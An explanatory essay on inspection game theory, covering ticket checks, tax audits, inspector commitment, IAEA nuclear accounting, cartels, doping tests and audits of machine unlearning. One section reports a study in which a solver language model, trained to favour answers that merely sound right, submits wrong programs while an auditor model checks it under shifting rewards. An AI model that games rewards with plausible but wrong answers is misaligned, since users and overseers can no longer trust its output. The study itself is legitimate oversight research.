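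Some incentives for good behaviour also change the cost of an inspection. Suppose the railway pays 1 to every passenger it checks who has a ticket. Checking an honest passenger now costs it 2 instead of 1. The railway is then willing to check only if it expects to catch more dodgers, so the equilibrium violation rate rises from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent. Larger fines lower the violation rate if the railway keeps the money, as in Munich.

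Daniele Nosenzo, Theo Offerman, Martin Sefton and Ailko van der Veen tested this contrast in *Encouraging compliance* (2014). In theory, fines for violators reduce violations and bonuses for compliance increase them. In the laboratory, fines did reduce violations, and bonuses did less harm than predicted. This fits the Leipzig results, because people seem to respond to the direct incentive to comply, even though the bonus also discourages inspection.

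Inspectors don't always relax when penalties rise, either. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) had 675 people play a single round in groups of three. One player could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. Another chose the detection probability, from 25 to 85 percent, with higher probabilities costing more. Harsher penalties went with more monitoring when a player had chosen the penalty, but monitoring stayed about the same when the computer drew the penalty at random.

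Monitors may see a deliberately harsh penalty as a sign that someone takes the offence seriously. Potential takers, however, knew the penalty but not the detection probability, and on average they guessed about the same probability whatever the penalty was. A legislature that raises a fine may therefore get more monitoring without making potential offenders feel more likely to be caught. The experiment had only one round, so it can't show whether monitors would have kept up their efforts after a long run of honest behaviour.

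### A language model and its auditor

Agarwal and colleagues train two language models, a solver and an auditor that can challenge the solver's answers. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so these models also adjust to each other by experience, and neither has to reason about penalties.

In their basic model, the auditor earns *R* for catching a bad answer, pays *a* for each audit and loses a further *f* if the answer turns out to be good. The solver gains Ω from giving a bad answer, for example because earlier training favoured answers that merely sound right. *D* is the difference between its rewards for passing and failing an audit. The mixed equilibrium is

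share of good answers = (*R* − *a*) / (*R* + *f*), and share of answers audited = Ω / *D*.

The share of bad answers is therefore (*a* + *f*) / (*R* + *f*). If *f* is zero, this is *a*/*R*, the cost of an inspection divided by its value, as in the railway example. The penalty for failing an audit affects only *D*, so it changes only how often the auditor inspects.

A designer can put this equilibrium at any pair of rates by choosing the rewards. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that it is generally not a stable attractor, so two models that learn gradually won't necessarily move towards it. The state the designer would like best, with good answers and no audits, isn't an equilibrium.

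Their solution is to keep changing the rewards. In the experiment, the solver writes a Python program or declines to answer, and the auditor can respond with a short test meant to expose a bug. After each block of training, a controller measures how well the pair does on separate problems and picks one of eight sets of rewards for the next block. It favours sets that have scored well, but still tries those with little data so far. The rewards change slowly enough for both models to adapt before the next measurement.

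Both models started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model for programming. Agarwal and colleagues count a wrong program as a hallucination if the solver submits it instead of declining to answer. Over 80 blocks of training, the changing rewards cut hallucinations from 61.9 percent of all answers to 28.6 percent. Two versions with fixed rewards ended at 60.8 and 59.8 percent, and a solver trained alone ended at 62.2 percent. The rate with changing rewards was 52 percent lower than the best of these.

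Part of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it hallucinated on 57 percent, compared with 84 percent for one of the fixed-reward versions. But it declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall. The researchers also trained each version only once, so luck may explain some of the difference.

The experiment suggests that institutions can benefit from having someone measure violations directly and adjust the rewards of both sides, but it doesn't show that a government could do this. The controller can identify wrong programs by running tests, while a tax authority can't look up the correct answer for every return. The controller can also change the auditor's rewards after every block of training, without negotiating with inspectors or asking a parliament for money when inspectors have found nothing. Some of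 the remaining errors also don't resemble violations, because a small model often gets a program wrong when it can't solve the problem, and no penalty for the solver or reward for the auditor can deter that.

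## How a binding inspection policy can bring violations to zero

An inspector who adjusts to experience inspects less often when checks find few violations, and violations then rise again. Inspector commitment, an announced inspection policy that the inspector cannot quietly abandon, prevents this. The literature calls it inspector leadership because the inspector moves first and the inspectee responds knowing the odds of inspection.

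The mathematician Michael Maschler worked out the idea of a binding inspection policy in 1966, starting from an arms control game in which the inspector has fewer visits than the inspectee has chances to cheat. Von Stengel explains in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016) that the inspector announces the odds of a visit and lets something like a roulette wheel decide, so that the inspectee can verify the odds. They are essentially the same odds the inspector would have used without the announcement, but the inspectee now complies for certain as long as any visits remain.

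### A rate just above the threshold

In the ticket example, a fare dodger gains 10 on an unchecked trip and loses 40 on a checked one. Each check costs the railway 1, and each missed dodger costs it 20. If the railway makes a new decision each morning, it checks 20 percent of trips, and passengers dodge the fare on 5 percent.

If the railway instead binds itself to checking 21 percent of trips, a dodger gains 0.79 × 10 = 7.9 on average and loses 0.21 × 40 = 8.4, so every passenger who weighs the odds pays the fare. Over 1,000 trips, the railway makes 210 checks instead of 200, but its total cost from checks and missed dodgers falls from 1,000 to 210 because it no longer loses money to dodgers. Passengers are no worse off on average, because the dodgers' savings and penalties used to cancel out.

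A railway bound to a fixed inspection rate keeps checking even when nobody dodges, so *c*/*h* no longer determines the violation rate. Commitment can save money even when a check costs more than the loss it prevents. If each check cost 30, a railway without a binding policy would never check, everyone would dodge, and it would lose 20 per trip. If it bound itself to checking 21 percent of trips, nobody would dodge and it would spend only 6.3 per trip on checks.

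At an inspection rate of exactly 20 percent, passengers are indifferent between paying and dodging the fare, and the railway's costs depend on which they choose. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee complies, and noted that a slightly higher inspection rate would do almost as well if the inspectee didn't. Rudolf Avenhaus, Akira Okada and Shmuel Zamir later showed that the assumption follows from the game. If passengers dodged at 20 percent, the railway would want to inspect just above that rate. But it could always save a little more by moving from 20.1 percent to 20.01, then to 20.001, so no rate would be best. In the only equilibrium, therefore, passengers pay at 20 percent. A real railway can choose 21 percent and pay an extra 0.01 per trip.

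The railway should make that margin large, because promising slightly too few inspections is far worse than promising none. If it checks 19 percent of trips, dodging gains a passenger 8.1 and loses 7.6 on average, so everyone dodges. The railway then loses 16.39 per trip, compared with 1 if it had promised nothing. Checking 30 percent would cost 0.3 and deter any passenger who gains less than about 17 from dodging, which allows for some error in the railway's estimate of that gain.

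*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) reports that various international safeguards systems already work this way, with inspectors telling the inspected party their procedures in advance. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of a 1996 book by Avenhaus and Morton Canty, observes that inspectees in practice comply in the vast majority of cases. We would expect this if inspectors can credibly commit to their procedures, but it would also happen without commitment if inspections cost little compared with the harm they prevent.

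### The temptation to stop

Once every passenger pays, a manager could save money by cancelling tomorrow's checks, and passengers would keep buying tickets until they noticed. But if passengers expect the manager to do this, announcing the checks deters no one.

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, call such announcements "empty threats." The problem is especially clear in income tax, because taxpayers file their returns before the authority chooses whom to audit. By then an audit can recover unpaid tax, but it can't make that year's returns more honest.

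In their model, taxpayers have either a high or a low income, and some taxpayers always report honestly. Suppose 450 of 1,000 taxpayers have low incomes and owe 10 each, while the other 550 owe 30 each. A high earner who reports a low income saves 20. An audit costs 4, and if it exposes a false report, it recovers the 20 and adds a fine of 20. The authority is willing to audit low reports only if at least one in ten is false. In equilibrium, 50 high earners therefore report low incomes, so 50 of the 500 low reports are false, and the authority audits half of the 500.

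Fifty high earners cheat whether 200 or 400 are willing to, as the share who cheat falls from a quarter to an eighth. A higher tax on high earners reduces evasion. If they owed 50 instead of 30, exposing a false report would bring in 60, and only about 32 of them could cheat before audits became worthwhile. A larger fine also reduces evasion, but Graetz and colleagues find that, as in the Munich model, only an infinite fine would end it.

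If the authority could bind itself to auditing 51 percent of low reports, nobody would gain by cheating. It would make about 230 audits instead of 250, and its revenue after audit costs would rise from 20,000 to about 20,080. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) also finds that audits are more frequent without commitment, in a model where a principal hires an agent and only the agent knows the cost of production.

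### When commitment raises revenue but leaves evasion

When there are many income levels, a committed tax authority may choose to let some evasion continue. *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) compares random audits with a cut-off rule, under which the authority audits only people who report less than a certain income. It finds that cut-off rules are the cheapest way to get truthful reports when taxes and fines are fixed sums.

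Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein (1998), in *Tax Compliance*, give an example with a proportional tax and a limited budget. Incomes are spread evenly between $20,000 and $40,000, and the tax rate is 30 percent. The penalty is twice the unpaid tax, an audit costs $500, and the authority can audit 20 percent of returns. By the deterrence condition, a one-in-three chance of an audit is enough to keep a taxpayer honest. The authority can afford to audit a third of the reports below $32,000. (The survey gives the cut-off as $36,000, but that would require audits of about 27 percent of returns, and only $32,000 fits its revenue figure.)

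Everyone who earns less than $32,000 reports honestly. Those who earn more report exactly $32,000, because nobody audits reports of that amount. The policy yields $8,420 per return after audit costs, compared with $7,520 without commitment. Yet 40 percent of taxpayers still evade some tax without being caught by the audits.

Without commitment, in one possible equilibrium every taxpayer understates their income by the same amount. In this example, that amount would be about $560 if the authority could afford all the audits it wanted. The unpaid tax and penalty on $560 come to roughly $500, just enough to pay for the audit.

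Neither model describes real tax systems very well. If authorities followed a binding cut-off rule, audits would find only honest taxpayers, but real audits find plenty of dishonest ones. Andreoni and colleagues also know of no tax agency that announces its audit rule before people file, and most agencies guard theirs closely. Even if an agency always follows its rule, the rule can't work as a promise to taxpayers who don't know it. Tax authorities have hardly tried inspector commitment, so persistent tax evasion is weak evidence against it.

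### Holding the inspector to the policy

A protected budget removes the manager's temptation to save money by cancelling ticket checks. Suppose the city gives the railway 210 for every 1,000 trips, which it must either spend on checks or return. Cancelling a check then saves the manager nothing. The city council now has the temptation to save money instead, because it has to renew the budget each year.

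The council might be easier to persuade if it counted the violations that inspections prevent. Alm, Jackson and McKee cite an estimate, from US state data for 1977 to 1986, that every dollar audits raised directly came with another six from their wider effect on compliance. If the same ratio held for Munich's ticket inspectors, who recovered about half their cost, they would have been worth three and a half times their cost. Nobody has shown that it does, but the treasurer's accounts left out deterrence.

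An inspector will find it harder to abandon the policy quietly if outsiders can verify the random draws. A railway could publish its 21 percent rate, choose trains by lottery once passengers are on board, and release the list at the end of the day. Passengers would learn which trains were drawn too late to avoid the checks, but they could notice if the railway stopped inspecting. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections and a public device for drawing them at random.

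Automatic checks go further because nobody has to decide each day whether to inspect. A ticket gate checks every passenger, even if the previous thousand all had tickets. In income tax, employers and banks report what they have paid people, and computers compare these reports with tax returns. According to Andreoni and colleagues, the US tax authority received about 340 million such reports in 1965 and over a billion in 1990. By 1992 they covered about three quarters of the income that people should have reported. Once the system exists, one more comparison costs almost nothing, so the authority has little reason to skip it. However, *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) finds that while face-to-face audits generally improve later compliance, cheaper audits by post sometimes reduce it.

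Another approach is to change what inspectors earn. In 1974, Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed either penalizing signs of weak enforcement or rewarding success. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) analyses both proposals. Becker and Stigler preferred rewards, but a reward for catching violators, like revenue from fines, disappears once everyone complies.

*Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) describes a contract that avoids this problem. The government hands the audits to a manager and binds itself only to a rule for the manager's pay. The manager gets a reward for meeting the audit budget target if the audits produce no fines, and a reward proportional to the fines if they do. Taxpayers know that the manager will keep auditing and will pursue anyone who cheats, so they behave as they would if the government had committed to the audits itself. Andreoni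 and colleagues warn that the model leaves out corruption, and that tax collectors with similar contracts have often been corrupt. Someone also has to confirm that the audits took place.

Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, considers an auditor who can't commit to how often it will audit. The other party reports to a mediator, who then chooses a contract partly at random. The auditor sees the contract but not the report, and the remaining uncertainty can give it a reason to audit.

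Achim and Knoepfle (2024) show that an inspector that cannot commit to a policy can sometimes still get full effort and truthful self-reports from an agent it deals with over time. The ticket example suggests why. Cancelling one day's checks saves the railway 0.21 per trip that day. If passengers notice and return to dodging on 5 percent of trips, the railway's costs rise by 0.79 per trip on every later day. Unless the railway cares very little about the future, it should keep checking. This reasoning holds only if the people being inspected can tell that checks have stopped, and train passengers can tell this more easily than taxpayers can.

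### Rewards that increase violations

Tsebelis advised rewarding inspectors, which reduces violations if the inspector decides afresh each time whether to inspect. If the railway receives a bonus of 100 for each dodger it catches, the equilibrium violation rate falls from 5 percent to 1/120, or about 0.8 percent. But Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, finds that when the inspector commits to a policy first, stronger incentives to enforce the law can make violations more frequent.

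This can happen with the same bonus. A railway that announces a 21 percent check rate deters everyone and spends 0.21 per trip on checks. If it announces 19 percent, everyone dodges. The railway catches 19 percent of passengers and collects 100 from each, which leaves it 2.61 ahead per trip after paying for the checks and covering its losses from the dodgers it missed. It is therefore better off with dodgers than without them, and because it can commit to a check rate, it can choose one low enough that passengers keep dodging.

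With identical passengers, this happens only if the bonus is above about 80. Below that, the railway loses more from missed dodgers than it gains in bonuses, so it prefers to deter dodging. A smaller bonus can still lead to dodging if some passengers are hard to deter. Suppose again that one passenger in ten has a fare of 30 and pays only if the railway checks at least 60 percent of trips. Without a bonus, a railway that leads would check slightly more than 60 percent and nobody would dodge. With a bonus above about 13, it would do better to check slightly less than 60 percent and let those passengers dodge.

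At the threshold check rate of 20 percent, Munich's railway nets an average of 9.8 per trip whether passengers pay or dodge. If it cares only about revenue, it therefore gains nothing by deterring dodgers, and any bonus for catching them would give it a reason to want more dodging. Andreozzi's result is a good argument for paying inspectors for inspections rather than for catching violators, or for letting someone who bears the harm of violations set the inspection rate.

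### Violators with unusually large gains

An inspector can keep its promise perfectly and still face someone for whom violation is worthwhile. Rearranging the deterrence condition gives the largest gain that a detection probability *p* and a penalty *F* can deter:

*g* ≤ *pF* / (1 − *p*).

With a penalty of 40, a detection probability of 20 percent deters gains up to 10. At 50 percent the limit is 40, and at 90 percent it is 360. (If each inspection misses one violation in ten, even constant inspection can't deter a gain above 360.)

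Suppose an inspector oversees 1,000 firms and can't tell them apart. Of them, 950 would each gain 10 by violating a rule, 40 would each gain 30, and the last ten would each gain 200. An inspection still costs 1 and a missed violation costs 20.

| Announced inspection rate | Firms that violate | Cost of inspections | Cost of missed violations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 50 | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |
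| 43% | 10 | 430 | 114 | 544 |
| 84% | 0 | 840 | 0 | 840 |

The cheapest policy is to inspect 43 percent of firms and accept that ten will violate the rule. Unlike an inspector without commitment, one who can commit to a policy could end the violations by inspecting more, but the extra inspections would cost 410 and prevent losses of 114.

If the inspector knew which firms had the most to gain from violating, it could inspect each group at the rate needed to deter it, and all 1,000 firms would comply at a total cost of about 225. Tax agencies try something similar when they sort taxpayers into audit classes by source and level of income.

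Raising the penalty to about 265 would also deter the last ten firms at an inspection rate of 43 percent. But a firm can't pay more than it owns, and Graetz and colleagues cap tax and fines at the taxpayer's income for the same reason. Stigler also pointed out that if a small offence carries the maximum penalty, someone who has decided to commit one has no reason to avoid a bigger one.

### Greenberg's three groups

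Some schemes use a taxpayer's record to get more deterrence from each audit. Greenberg (1984), in *Avoiding tax avoidance*, divides taxpayers into three groups. The tax authority audits members of the first group, which is small, with a reasonable probability. It rarely audits members of the second, which is large, and it audits everyone in the third every year.

Taxpayers in the first group cheat, and those caught by an audit move to the second. There they report honestly, because a second offence would put them in the third group permanently. If an audit shows that they reported honestly, they return to the first group, where they can cheat again without risking a move to the third.

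Suppose the authority audits 19 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second each year. Equal numbers of people move in each direction when the first group contains 5 percent of taxpayers and the second 95 percent. Only the first group cheats, so the evasion rate is 5 percent, and the authority audits just 1.9 percent of all taxpayers. Cutting the audit rate in the second group to 0.1 percent shrinks the first group, and therefore the evasion rate, to about 0.5 percent. Greenberg's scheme can therefore make evasion arbitrarily rare within any budget. Evasion never reaches zero, because the second group must face some chance of an audit, and audits keep sending honest people back to the first group.

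The scheme works only if taxpayers are very patient and believe the authority's threat. With a 1 percent chance of an audit each year, someone in the second group who cheated every year would get away with it for about a century on average. The consequences of being caught would deter only a taxpayer who gave the very distant future nearly the same weight as the present. The authority also has to convince people that it would audit the third group forever, even though everyone in it would report honestly. Andreoni and colleagues reject the equilibrium because this threat is not credible. If people believed the threat, the third group should be empty and the authority would have no one in it to audit, but that belief requires the same commitment as a simple announced inspection rate.

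### How much compliance is worth paying for

In 1970 Stigler, like Becker, argued that society should aim only for as much compliance as it is willing to pay for. The 1,000-firm example and the tax example both support this view. Even with an unlimited audit budget, a tax authority that wanted to maximize revenue after costs would set its cut-off at about $39,400. Auditing reports above that would cost more than the extra tax it brought in, so the richest 3 percent of taxpayers would each hide up to about $560.

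A government should stop even sooner than that. Andreoni and colleagues cite work by Isabel Sanchez and Joel Sobel showing that a government concerned with general welfare will usually give its tax authority less money than the authority wants. If the last dollar spent on audits raises exactly one dollar, the government has used a dollar's worth of work just to move a dollar from a taxpayer to the treasury.

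This justifies tolerating some evasion, but not necessarily as much as there is now. Andreoni and colleagues also report estimates that another dollar of enforcement would have raised six dollars or more from some groups of US taxpayers. With returns that high, a government could well spend more on audits before reaching Stigler's limit.

Stigler's reasoning leads to a different answer when a single violation is catastrophic. Among the 1,000 firms, inspecting 84 percent is the cheapest policy when a missed violation costs more than about 72. If a missed violation costs 10,000, inspecting 43 percent has an expected cost of more than 57,000, while inspecting 84 percent achieves full compliance for 840.

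A low violation rate is not very reassuring in that case. Suppose only 100 firms are subject to the rule, and each has a 1 percent chance of being one that gains 200. At an inspection rate of 43 percent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one firm violates the rule, and a 44 percent chance that at least one does so undetected.

The inspector may also not know the size of the largest gain, and any detection probability below 100 percent fails to deter a violation if the gain is large enough. Reducing what a violator stands to gain can help. If the largest gain fell from 200 to 30, the inspector could deter all 1,000 firms by inspecting 43 percent of them.

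## Detection errors and false alarms

The ticket inspectors in the earlier examples fined every dodger they checked and nobody else. Many real inspectors rely on a measurement or a sample, which can mislead them. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, describe the inspector's task as a statistical test. The inspector starts by assuming that the inspectee complied, then decides whether the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. A false alarm occurs when the inspector rejects it even though the inspectee complied. The opposite error is missing a violation.

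Missed violations weaken deterrence by lowering the detection probability *p*. False alarms weaken it too, because they make compliance less rewarding. Suppose that an honest passenger has a chance *q* of a wrongful fine. With a fare of 10 and a fine of 50, a dodger pays 50*p* on average and an honest passenger pays 10 + 50*q*. The deterrence condition becomes

*p* − *q* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *F*),

which is 0.2 here, as before. If the inspectors' card readers accept 10 percent of invalid tickets and reject 5 percent of valid ones, the railway has to check 23.5 percent of trips instead of 20.

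### Measuring missing plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. At a reactor, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, and none should be missing. At a plant that handles plutonium as a powder or a liquid, they depend on measurements. The plant takes stock at intervals, and its accounts give

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

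This figure is rarely zero even if nobody has taken anything, because every weighing and chemical analysis is slightly off. The IAEA expects the error to have a standard deviation (roughly, its typical size) of 0.2 percent of the material at uranium enrichment plants, 1 percent at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, and 25 percent at waste stores.

The agency's quantity goal is to be able to conclude that nobody diverted a "significant quantity" of nuclear material between two stocktakings. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

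Consider a plant that extracts 800 kg of plutonium between stocktakings. One percent of that is 8 kg, so the typical error is as large as the theft that inspectors are looking for. If the errors follow a bell curve, the inspectors face these choices:

| Raise the alarm if more than this is missing | False alarms | Chance of detecting an 8 kg theft | Chance of detecting a 24 kg theft |
|---|---|---|---|
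| 18.6 kg | 1% | 9% | 75% |
| 13.2 kg | 5% | 26% | 91% |
| 6.7 kg | 20% | 56% | 98% |
| −2.3 kg | 61% | 90% | over 99% |

To detect an 8 kg theft nine times out of ten, the inspectors would have to raise the alarm even when the plant seemed to have gained 2 kg, and 61 percent of their checks at honest plants would end in a false alarm. This would also deter theft less than a 20 percent false alarm rate would, because theft would raise the chance of an alarm by only 29 percentage points instead of 36.

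The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability low, for example at 1 percent, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. An alarm leads to further checks before anyone accuses a state. Repeating a measurement averages out random errors, but it doesn't help with a badly calibrated scale that is wrong by the same amount every time.

Some critics think the agency should aim to detect smaller thefts. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an earlier proposal to cut the significant quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would make the plutonium figure about 1 kg. At the example plant, with the alarm set for a 1 percent false alarm rate, the chance of detecting a 1 kg theft is 1.4 percent.

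More frequent stocktaking helps inspectors detect a large theft made all at once. If the plant took stock after every 200 kg, the typical error would be 2 kg, and inspectors would detect an 8 kg theft in one period 95 percent of the time. But if a thief took 2 kg in each of four periods, the chance of an alarm would be 9 percent per period, or about 32 percent over all four. Testing the sum of the four results would raise this only to 37 percent, even if the errors in different periods were independent.

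Thieves can also spread their theft across containers. The IAEA has a formula for how many containers to check:

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)),

where *N* is the number of containers, *D* is how many a thief would have to empty, and β is the chance of missing all of those. If 100 containers hold 2 kg each, a thief has to empty four to get 8 kg, and inspectors who want a 90 percent chance of finding an empty one must check 44. For a 50 percent chance they need only 16. But the thief could instead take 80 grams from every container. Each would then be 4 percent short, and inspectors would need precise instruments to notice.

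The IAEA also decides how quickly it has to detect a theft, using estimates of how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into bomb components. The estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. An annual stocktaking is too slow for separated plutonium, so inspectors also visit between stocktakings and use cameras and seals while they are away.

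According to FDD (2017), the agency fully met its quantity goal in 2000 at 88 percent of the 276 facilities with material such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and its timeliness goals at 85 percent. These figures measure how often inspectors completed their planned checks, not how often states complied.

### Violations that fit inside the noise

A small violation may be profitable even when the penalty would deter a large one. Suppose a factory gains 10 for each unit it emits above the limit, and the regulator's measurement has a typical error of one unit. The regulator sets its alarm so that 1 percent of compliant factories trigger it, and the fine is 100.

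Exceeding the limit by three units gains the factory 30, but it raises the chance of a fine from 1 to 75 percent, which adds 74 to the expected fine. Exceeding it by half a unit gains 5 and raises the chance only to 3.4 percent, which adds about 2.4. A factory that compares these amounts will therefore exceed the limit slightly, and the regulator will rarely detect it.

A fine of 41 deters the three-unit excess, but deterring the smallest excesses would take a fine of about 375. Compliant factories would then lose 3.75 per test to false alarms. The regulator could instead set the limit slightly below the level at which emissions do harm and accept that most factories will exceed it a little. This works less well for plutonium, because small thefts can add up to enough for a bomb.

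### Punishment when nobody has cheated

If the same parties deal with each other for years, they can discourage cheating by threatening to stop cooperating. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study how this works when the parties can't clearly see what the others are doing. Their example is a cartel whose members agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm would profit from secretly producing more. The others see only the market price, which falls if someone cheats but also if customers buy less.

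The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, each firm goes back to producing whatever is best for itself. This price war lasts for a fixed time, and then cooperation resumes. All the firms suffer because they can't tell who is responsible and can't punish one firm alone.

Suppose each firm earns 10 a month while cooperating and 4 during a price war. Cheating for a month earns a firm an extra 3 but raises the chance of a price war from 1 percent to 21 percent. A three-month war costs the firm about 17.5 in lost profit, so the added risk costs it about 3.5 on average, which is more than it gains by cheating. A two-month war would be too short to deter cheating.

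In this equilibrium, Green and Porter write, "no firm ever defects from the cartel." But low demand still triggers price wars. In the example, the firms spend about 3 percent of their months punishing one another even though none of them has cheated.

When the price falls, each firm can work out that nobody cheated. Cheating is unprofitable for the others, so the low price must come from weak demand. The firm still joins the price war, because once the others increase production, it does best by doing the same. If the firms agreed to overlook low prices because everyone was honest, cheating would no longer carry any risk, and they would start to cheat.

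The model assumes a stable industry in which firms choose only how much to produce and know everything about one another except past and present output. Price wars occur in the model because the price is an unreliable signal of cheating. If it revealed cheating perfectly, the threat of a price war would be enough to prevent it. Green and Porter show that recurring price wars can also occur in a working cartel, although economists had often taken them as evidence that attempts to form one kept failing. Similarly, a compliance regime with regular accusations and penalties may have a violation rate of zero.

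Even a low rate of false alarms makes at least one likely over time. If a regime has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 70 percent (1 − 0.99^120), even if everybody complies throughout.

To reduce that to 5 percent, the monthly false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.04 percent. If errors follow a bell curve, the inspector would have to raise the alarm threshold from 2.3 to 3.3 standard deviations. That would lower the chance of detecting a three-standard-deviation violation in a given month from 75 percent to 37 percent.

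In a 1992 passage quoted in *Green Porter Model and APS1986* (2010), the economist David Pearce argues that punishing a wider range of outcomes mildly is generally less efficient than punishing a narrower range more severely, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well. The same holds in the factory example. Acting on weaker evidence, with 20 percent false alarms instead of 1 percent, reduces the fine needed to deter a three-unit excess only from 41 to 38, but raises the average cost to a compliant factory from 0.4 to 7.6 per test. The argument is weaker if a severe punishment could do lasting damage, such as ending the agreement.

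### A free test that makes mistakes

The cartel's threat works because each firm wants to join a price war once the others have started one. An enforcer who cares about justice, by contrast, would rather not punish someone who is probably innocent. *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring* (Kirstein 2009) shows that this reluctance can allow violations to continue even if testing is free.

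An athlete decides whether to dope, and a test then comes back positive or negative. A clean athlete tests negative with probability *r* and a doped one with probability *w*. The test is informative but makes both kinds of error, so 0 < *w* < *r* < 1. The enforcer sees the result and decides whether to punish. The enforcer gains *G* from a correct punishment and loses *L* from a wrongful one, where *G* and *L* are both positive.

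Full compliance is not an equilibrium. If every athlete were clean, every positive result would be a false alarm. An enforcer who understood this would ignore positive results, and athletes could then dope without risk. Kirstein finds three equilibria. The last column gives the violation rate in each, for a test that flags 1 percent of clean athletes and misses 10 percent of dopers, assuming that the harm of a wrongful punishment is ten times the benefit of a correct one.

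| Equilibrium | Whom the enforcer punishes | Violation rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyrannic | Everyone | 100% | 100% |
| Draconian | All positives and some negatives | *rL* / (*rL* + *wG*) | 99% |
| Lenient | Some positives and no negatives | (1 − *r*)*L* / ((1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *w*)*G*) | 10% |

In the tyrannic equilibrium, the enforcer and the athletes each stick to a fixed action. If the enforcer punishes everyone regardless of the test result, athletes might as well dope, and if all athletes dope, punishing everyone is correct. Fixed actions can't be sustained in the ordinary inspection game, where an inspector who always checks punishes only the guilty, so people comply and the inspector then wants to stop checking.

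The lenient equilibrium works like the one on the railway. Of 1,000 athletes, 100 dope. The test flags 90 of them and nine of the 900 clean athletes. Punishing all 99 would do 90 units of good, from punishing the dopers, and 90 units of harm, from punishing the clean athletes, so the enforcer is willing to punish only some of them. If fewer athletes doped, a larger share of the positives would be innocent, and the enforcer would punish no one. If doping is worth 10 to an athlete and the penalty is 50, the enforcer punishes 22 percent of positives. Doubling the penalty halves the share punished and leaves doping at 10 percent.

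(The lenient and draconian equilibria also require a penalty large enough to deter doping if the enforcer always followed the test. Otherwise only the tyrannic one remains.)

In the lenient equilibrium, a better test that cuts false alarms from 1 percent to 0.1 percent reduces doping from 10 percent to 1.1 percent. In the draconian equilibrium, a better test makes doping slightly more common.

The formula for the lenient equilibrium implies that a test can bring about full compliance even if it misses some dopers, as long as it never accuses a clean athlete. Kirstein concludes that the test must be perfect. But if there are no false accusations, *r* is 1 and the violation rate is zero. A positive result then proves guilt, so the enforcer has no reason to hesitate.

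Rules can also change the outcome. If the law forbids punishing anyone who tests negative, the tyrannic and draconian equilibria disappear. If it also requires a penalty for every positive, the enforcer has a binding policy and nobody dopes. But the enforcer must then punish ten of every 1,000 clean athletes in each round of tests, knowing that all of them are innocent.

### Checking whether an AI model has forgotten

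Privacy laws in the EU and China let people ask companies to delete their data. If a company has already trained an AI model on the data, deleting the files isn't enough, because the data still influence the model. Removing that influence without retraining the model from scratch is called machine unlearning. Unlearning tends to make the model worse, so companies have a reason to do it badly. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models an auditor who checks whether companies have removed the data's influence.

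The company chooses a number ε that measures how much influence may remain, from zero for complete removal to infinity for ignoring the request. The auditor runs *m* tests, and the company fails if it fails any one of them. The chance of failing is

1 − ξ^*m* · e^(−*m*ε),

where ξ is slightly below 1 and mainly reflects false alarms. If we ignore those, a company with an ε of 0.1 fails a single test 10 percent of the time, but it fails at least one of ten tests 63 percent of the time and at least one of thirty 95 percent of the time. This is optimistic, because it assumes that the auditor has the best possible test and that errors in different tests are independent.

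More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test has a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a company that has removed the data completely still fails an audit of thirty tests 26 percent of the time. At 5 percent, which Lin and colleagues mention as a common upper limit, it fails 79 percent of the time. Their main analysis leaves out false alarms, but they report that its main conclusions still hold when false alarms are included.

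The model has a single equilibrium, in which the auditor always does some testing and the company removes part of the data's influence but never all of it. With a fine of 20, a cost of 1 per test and the researchers' other settings, their equations give these results, again without false alarms:

| Share of training data to delete | Remaining influence (ε) | Tests per audit | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
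| 2% | 0.084 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.141 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.167 | 7.2 | 70% |

As deletion requests rise from 5 to 10 percent of the data, the company removes less of the influence of the data it was asked to delete, which makes the failure easier to detect. The auditor can therefore run slightly fewer tests and still catch the company more often. Lin and colleagues see a possible parallel in China, which in 2025 began requiring less frequent data audits, although it may have had other reasons.

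Higher fines improve deletion, but with diminishing returns. When the company has to delete 5 percent of the data, doubling the fine from 20 to 40 lowers ε from 0.141 to about 0.097, and doubling the fine again to 80 lowers ε to about 0.062. Announcing the number of tests in advance always leaves the auditor better off overall. But if the auditor cares enough about fine revenue relative to privacy, it announces fewer tests than it would run without an announcement, and the company deletes less thoroughly.

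The finding that deletion is never complete is weaker evidence against auditing than it seems. The model assumes that damage to the AI system grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so no finite fine could make complete removal worthwhile, even with constant audits. Lin and colleagues also based their numbers on a small model that recognises handwritten digits, and the damage from forgetting may be quite different for a large language model.

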